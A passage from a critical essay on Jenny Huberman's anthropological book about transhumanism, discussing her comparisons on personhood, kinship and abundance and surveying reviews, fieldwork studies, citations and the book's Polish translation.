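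She also explains how transhumanists differ from the Ojibwa. Transhumanists believe in impersonal laws of nature and hope to master them. They tend to be optimistic, whereas the Ojibwa were suspicious, and many trust competition more than reciprocity. Even so, she concludes that transhumanist science may return people to a world in which personal forces matter more and more.

Huberman does not discuss two further differences. An Ojibwa hunter could seek a *pawágan*'s favour but could not choose its character, whereas Yudkowsky wants engineers to settle a machine's motives before it has any power. Huberman also combines two separate concerns, Rothblatt's worry that people might wrong a conscious computer and Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent machine might harm people, which it could do without being a person. The Ojibwa had no reason to separate these concerns, because the powerful beings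 they dealt with were all persons. The comparison is most convincing as an account of how people feel when they depend on something stronger whose intentions they cannot be sure of.

### New kinds of relatives

Huberman found kinship harder to study because transhumanists write little about the family. One transhumanist suggested to her that this might be because many of them were childless men, and in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of members were male. She had to assemble their views from scattered discussions, and she compares them with the American kinship system that David Schneider described in 1968.

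Schneider divided American relatives into two kinds. Blood relatives share what he called biogenetic substance, half of it from each parent, and nothing can end their relationship. Spouses and in-laws are relatives by law and conduct, so their relationship can end. He placed a married man and woman at the centre of the system, with sexual intercourse that expressed their love and produced their children. Schneider insisted that this system was a set of cultural symbols, although Americans saw it as natural.

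Rothblatt would add digital relatives. She proposes that people will inherit "bemes", units of personality, belief and memory that she models on genes. A person's mind clone would have the same parents as the person, because Rothblatt considers the two one individual. Two mind clones could combine their bemes to produce a new individual, a "beman", with help from software fertility doctors. Rothblatt says minds are "deeper than matter", and so rejects the idea that blood is thicker than water. But she wants bemans to have the right to marry, and she expects love to hold these families together. She also keeps more of Schneider's system than her slogan suggests, because bemes are still a substance that children get from their parents.

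Robots might become relatives by caring for people. Huberman relies on Sahlins's later definition of kinship as a "mutuality of being", in which people take part in each other's lives. Her best evidence comes from the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who found that developers in Japan were marketing household robots as adopted members who would preserve the traditional extended family. The evidence from transhumanists is much thinner. It comes mainly from two writers on companion and sex robots, and Huberman acknowledges that neither explicitly discusses kinship.

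Advocates of designer babies make biology more important than it was in Schneider's account. The biophysicist Gregory Stock expects parents to select traits such as height and temperament, so they would have to give a child the right genes as well as life. Bostrom suggests that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, healthy and happy. Huberman contrasts this with Rothblatt's view that love is possible even between beings of flesh and beings of software.

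The most radical proposals do away with the couple. Istvan expects scientists to make both eggs and sperm from skin cells, which would let one person have a child alone, and he speculates that people living in computers might remove their own desire for children. George Dvorsky and Hughes, who argued in 2008 for a "postgender" society, want people to choose their gender traits. They foresee artificial wombs, children with several genetic parents, and contracts between small groups of adults in place of marriage. They also cite research on voles to suggest that drugs could strengthen or weaken a person's attachment to a partner.

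Huberman concludes that these transhumanists still treat biogenetic substance as important but see it as something to improve. Most of their plans still include love, and several still include legal ties. They reject the idea that children must come from sexual intercourse, and Dvorsky and Hughes also reject the male–female couple as the basis of the family.

This comparison makes transhumanists look more original than they are because it starts from 1968. As Huberman concedes, many Americans had abandoned parts of Schneider's system long before 2020. A comparison with contemporary families, including those formed through adoption, fertility treatment or same-sex partnership, would have shown what is new in transhumanist proposals.

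In 1984 Schneider also rejected the concept of kinship itself, arguing that anthropologists had imposed it on societies that did not recognize it as a distinct institution. Huberman reports this criticism and replies that research on kinship flourished anyway. The criticism does little to weaken her main comparison, because Americans and transhumanists both talk about families in these terms. It matters more for her brief examples from other societies, such as the Inuit groups in which people born on the same day are kin.

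### Wanting little and producing much

Sahlins wrote that people can satisfy their wants by producing much or desiring little. He argued that hunter-gatherers desired little and so lived in a kind of plenty. They moved often, which made possessions a burden. They shared what they had and enjoyed more leisure than American workers. Sahlins called this the "Zen road to affluence". He thought poverty was above all a relation between people, and that industrial society had made hunger an institution when its technical power was greatest. Huberman notes the criticism that he romanticized a hard life, but she keeps his point about distribution.

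None of the transhumanists Huberman discusses recommends wanting less. Drexler took up the problem of scarcity after reading *The Limits to Growth*, which predicted that continued economic growth would cause disaster in the twenty-first century. He objected that its models included only the Earth. He looked first to the resources of space and later to atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products inside a box resembling a printer. The promised productivity comes from the machines' small size. A machine ten million times smaller than another can perform ten million operations in the time the larger one takes to perform one, so the same mass of machinery could process far more material. But Drexler warns that sudden success could disrupt the livelihoods of half the world.

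Diamandis is more confident and trusts entrepreneurs to deliver abundance. He thinks people doubt it because their brains evolved to notice danger and to expect slow, local change. He relies on independent inventors, billionaire philanthropists and the world's four billion poorest people, who would join the global economy as customers and contribute ideas. He and his co-author, Steven Kotler, approvingly quote the view that rich philanthropists can take risks because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders.

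Huberman contrasts them with the Ju/'hoansi hunters of southern Africa, who ridiculed men who boasted about the meat they gave away, so that generosity would not become a source of power. She adds that Diamandis never questions the economic pyramid, since his plan depends on making a fortune from the people at the bottom.

Hughes shares Diamandis's faith in technology, but his democratic transhumanism relies on government more than on entrepreneurs. In a 2017 book, he and Kevin LaGrandeur warn that machines will displace workers and widen the gap between rich and poor. They make four proposals for the near future:

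- a six-hour working day, to share out the available jobs
- a basic income for every citizen
- small payments to the public, funded by fees on internet businesses that collect personal data
- subsidized technology for the poor, to help them acquire skills.

They suggest that, in the longer term, people who accept digital implants could work with intelligent machines in jobs that do not yet exist. Huberman calls this the "Cyborg Road to affluence". The proposal is a good example of the pressure she describes in her chapter on the body, though she does not make the connection. Someone who refused an implant would keep the right to morphological freedom but might never get one of these jobs, and Hughes's basic income would only partly make up for the loss.

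Huberman concludes that greater productivity will not by itself improve everyone's life, and that without suitable institutions it is likely to increase inequality. She sees the disagreement between Diamandis and Hughes as a version of the wider American debate over free-market capitalism and democratic socialism.

Her conclusion is sound, but it does not refute Diamandis. He predicts that living standards will rise worldwide, which could happen even if the gap between rich and poor widens, and she offers no figures on either trend. Sahlins's work does not settle the matter. He showed that human wants need not be endless, but the equality he described belonged to small, mobile groups with little property, and it is hard to see how billions of people in cities could copy them.

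### The final chapter

In the book's conclusion, Huberman finds a precedent in Marcel Mauss for using comparison to keep alternatives in mind. Mauss wrote about gift exchange in 1925 partly to remind Europeans that they had only recently turned man into an "economic animal".

Huberman sums up what transhumanists share as "Stronger, faster, freer, smarter". But they disagree about politics, and their values conflict. They celebrate individual effort but look forward to technology that would make much of it unnecessary, such as drugs that replace years of meditation. Kurzweil believes that human ideas drive evolution, while Pearce sees people as vehicles for their genes. Huberman thinks the most significant conflict is between morphological freedom and the new standards that enhancement may create.

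She also observes that transhumanists swing between visions of paradise and catastrophe, and she suspects that this is "splitting", the psychoanalysts' term for escaping mixed feelings by treating something as all good or all bad. Her own evidence counts against this diagnosis. Drexler hopes for abundance and plans for disruption in the same book, and Hughes's whole programme is based on the assumption that technology could turn out well or badly. Some of the apparent swing is disagreement between different transhumanists.

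Huberman argues that technologists' visions matter because they can attract money, talent and political support. Singularity University, which Diamandis and Kurzweil founded, teaches students to turn the world's problems into very large businesses. Thiel's fellowships give young people $100,000 to develop their ideas, provided they leave college. Thiel also spoke for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention, gave $1.25 million to his campaign and joined his transition team. This shows that a transhumanist can acquire political power, but his donation and endorsement are enough to explain that without transhumanism. The fellowships are better evidence for Huberman's argument, because through them Thiel decides which young people's ideas get funded.

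Huberman quotes the sociologist John Urry's warning against leaving the future to "states, corporations or technologists", and ends by asking what kind of future people want to create. Hughes has the most developed plan in the book for giving the public a say, but he told an interviewer that his institute had attracted no money.

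## How scholars received the book

Huberman's book has received little academic attention. There appear to be only two reviews, which together fill six pages, and Cambridge University Press lists 12 works that cite Huberman. Such lists usually miss some books and reference works, but a fuller count would probably still be modest. Two of the scholars who have discussed the book, Jon Bialecki and Abou Farman, make well-informed comments, but they belong to a very small circle, and Huberman used their work herself. The bibliography that the University of Łódź Press publishes with its Polish translation lists two pieces by Bialecki and six by Farman.

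### The two reviews

The theologian Oliver Dürr wrote the earlier and longer review, the four-page *Jenny Huberman. Transhumanism. From Ancestors to Avatars* (2022). It appeared in the journal *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences* in November 2022, so the book had attracted attention outside anthropology within two years of publication.

*Huberman, Jennifer. Transhumanism* (Bialecki 2024) is a two-page review in the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute* by an anthropologist who did fieldwork among Mormon transhumanists. Bialecki calls the book "a solid teaching text" and a welcome addition to a growing literature. He also thinks it corrects the temptation to believe transhumanists when they promise an escape from humanity, because their movement is arguably just another example of humanity. Cambridge prints this passage to promote the book, and publishers choose such passages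 for their praise, so it is weak evidence of how favorable the whole review is.

The first compliment concerns one of Huberman's two aims, and the book's design supports it. A teacher can assign a chapter alongside the classic study it discusses and ask students whether the comparison works.

The second compliment is more open to dispute, for reasons Bialecki himself gives elsewhere. In his Public Books essay on Farman and the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, he complains that anthropologists tend to assume people will muddle along in new circumstances much as they did in old ones. He sees the same habit in scholars who dismiss transhumanism as religion in denial. A book that presents transhumanists as one more example of humanity could easily have the same fault.

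Huberman largely avoids a bias towards continuity, because she records differences as well as likenesses, as she does between ancestors and avatars. Her choice of theory still affects what she finds. Wallace's model led her to look for stress behind the movement, which she found. But the bias does not always favour continuity, since her use of Schneider's 1968 account of kinship makes transhumanists look newer than they are. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than any general preference for the old or the new.

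In a footnote to the Public Books essay, Bialecki also writes that Huberman finds the concepts anthropologists designed for small, non-Western societies a good fit for communities that transhumanists have only imagined. This describes her use of the Tallensi and the Ojibwa well, but it fits the chapter on the body less well, since the grinders and their implants already exist and one of the groups she compares them with is American.

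### Comparison with the fieldworkers

Bialecki's review refers to a "relative explosion" of anthropological books on transhumanism, whereas Farman wrote in 2022 that there were only a handful of sustained studies. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the field had grown from almost nothing. Most of the other authors did the long fieldwork that Huberman decided against, and their results give some idea of what she missed.

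Farman's *On Not Dying* (2020) is about Americans who hope to defeat death, especially through cryonics. As Bialecki explains in Public Books, many transhumanists consider a frozen person "deanimated" instead of dead, as long as the information in the brain survives. Farman argues that death is partly a legal matter, since states help decide who counts as dead and what rights that person keeps. Huberman's chapter on immortality treats death mainly as transhumanists do, as a technical problem. She also compares Tallensi ritual with Rothblatt's predictions about mind clones. Cryonics would have been a fairer comparison because companies already store frozen people, so she would have been comparing two existing practices.

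Although Farman did fieldwork, *On Not Dying* is not mainly about daily life. The anthropologist Jean Langford, in *Biopolitics In Extremis*, describes it as more an analysis of secular views of death than an ethnography of cryonics, and observes that the people in it appear largely as representatives of intellectual positions. Huberman treats Pearce and Rothblatt in much the same way, so the two books are more alike than their methods suggest.

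Langford's main objection to Farman is that immortality makes sense as a goal only if death is an end, and people in other traditions may see death as a change from one being into another. Farman explains far more fully why some Americans want to go on as the same person for ever, but Huberman's broader book also introduces students to the Sora, who expect the dead to eventually become butterflies.

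Bernstein's *The Future of Immortality* (2019) helps distinguish the American features of transhumanism from the rest. Huberman could not do this from American sources alone, though she cites three of Bernstein's works and warns readers not to generalize. According to Public Books, Bernstein traces the Russian movement to Nikolai Fedorov, whose hope of resurrecting the dead inspired Russian Cosmism, a school that survived communist attempts to suppress it. Today's Russian transhumanists pursue cryonics, longer lives and links between minds and computers, much as Americans do. But many of them are openly collectivist, and some hope to restore the prestige that Russian science had in the early space age. Their views are stronger evidence than Fedorov's ideas alone that pursuing these technologies does not require individualism.

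According to Farman, Bernstein also found that Russian transhumanists, like North American ones, seek endless life while worrying constantly about extermination. Fear left over from the Cold War might explain this similarity, since Russia and the United States both lived through it, which gives some support to that half of Huberman's explanation of the movement's history. Bernstein's work does not support the other half, rivalry with American evangelicals, because that cannot explain the pattern in Russia.

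Bialecki's *Machines for Making Gods* (2022) makes the best case for fieldwork. He studied members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association and, in Farman's summary, argued that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". In both, people hope to resurrect the dead and believe that humans can become gods. Bialecki found that some members had joined for moral reasons, though their published statements might suggest that they were drawn by excitement about technology. They were troubled by their church's record on race, women and gay people, and transhumanism gave them a way to remain Mormon. Huberman wants to know what calling oneself a transhumanist does for a person, and manifestos rarely contain this sort of answer.

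Mormon transhumanists could also have helped Huberman with the family, on which her sources were thin. According to Reading Religion's *machines for making gods*, Bialecki discusses both resurrection and what polygamy means in an era of queerness. Mormons' church once practised plural marriage, which gives them reasons to think about future families that childless engineers in California may not share.

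David Valentine's fieldwork among space entrepreneurs is relevant to another gap in Huberman's evidence. Her public sources could not separate the influence of a vision from a simple desire for profit. An anthropologist who spends time inside a company can see what its founders do when the two conflict.

Even so, fieldworkers cannot observe everything that Huberman writes about. Bialecki points out in Public Books that they can only be with people in the present, and there are no posthumans to live among. Farman's and Bernstein's books also centre on death, so a reader curious about how transhumanists imagine happiness, the family and an economy without scarcity would learn more from Huberman, who shows how those plans fit together and where they conflict. Scholars may sometimes be able to combine depth with comparison. Farman describes a project at the University of Bergen, led by the anthropologist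 Annelin Eriksen, that compares six transhumanist cases in the United States and Russia.

### Citations and the Polish translation

In his encyclopedia entry, Farman credits Huberman with showing that transhumanists are changing ideas of kinship and personhood. He singles out her argument that they foresee a world like that of the Ojibwa, with many powerful nonhuman persons. He doesn't dispute any of this, and he goes further than she does when he writes that robots and digital relatives have already begun to alter the family of the future. Huberman's evidence for robots is mostly Japanese marketing, and the software relatives she describes exist only in Rothblatt's proposals.

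Huberman is most concerned about people who decline enhancement and then fall behind, while Farman criticizes transhumanists for excluding people from the start. He argues that they take white Americans, or Western-educated city dwellers more generally, as the people of the future and leave out other ways of living. This makes Huberman's Ojibwa comparison uncomfortable, because Ojibwa ideas may help to explain the world that transhumanists expect, but on Farman's account that world would have little room for the Ojibwa.

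Joshua Hurtado Hurtado, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, uses the book in a more openly political way. His *Exploited in immortality* (2023) cites Huberman for the idea that transhumanists regard the human organism as perfectible and death as an obstacle to overcome. He describes her work and Farman's as rich empirical accounts, which is generous to her chapter on immortality because she based it on published texts. He then adds a Marxist analysis of digital immortality, life extension and cryonics.

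He argues that capitalism shapes all three projects in the same ways. Companies turn more of human life into things they can sell, separate people from their own bodies and data, and make survival serve private profit. He begins with a story by Stanisław Lem in which a man receives so many artificial parts that his whole body becomes prosthetic. When the man cannot pay for them, the manufacturer demands them back, which would kill him, and then claims him as property.

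Hurtado Hurtado asks who would own the computers that run an avatar, which is a useful addition to Huberman's chapter on avatars. An avatar would depend on whoever maintained those computers, and Lem's story suggests how an owner could exploit that dependence. This is a more practical concern than Huberman's, as she uses capitalism mainly to explain transhumanist values, especially in her chapter on happiness.

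But he has not shown that the harms he predicts would follow. He calls his contribution primarily theoretical and mentions real organizations only as illustrations. His best evidence is that technology companies already make money from personal data, including memorial pages for the dead. That makes exploitation a reasonable fear, but a public or cooperative service could run the same software on different terms.

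The book's most substantial later use is its Polish translation, which the University of Łódź Press published in 2023. Tomasz Sieczkowski translated the book for a series whose title means "In Search of Ideas of the 21st Century". The philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk reviewed it for the press, but he and Sieczkowski both sit on the series' academic board, so his report is part of the publishing process and not an independent verdict.

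The Polish translation suits Huberman's teaching aim. The bibliography in the University of Łódź Press edition lists Polish editions of some of her sources, including Benedict's *Patterns of Culture*, but lists the works by Fortes and Hallowell only in English. For Polish students who do not read English easily, Huberman's chapters may be the most convenient introduction to the Tallensi and the Ojibwa.
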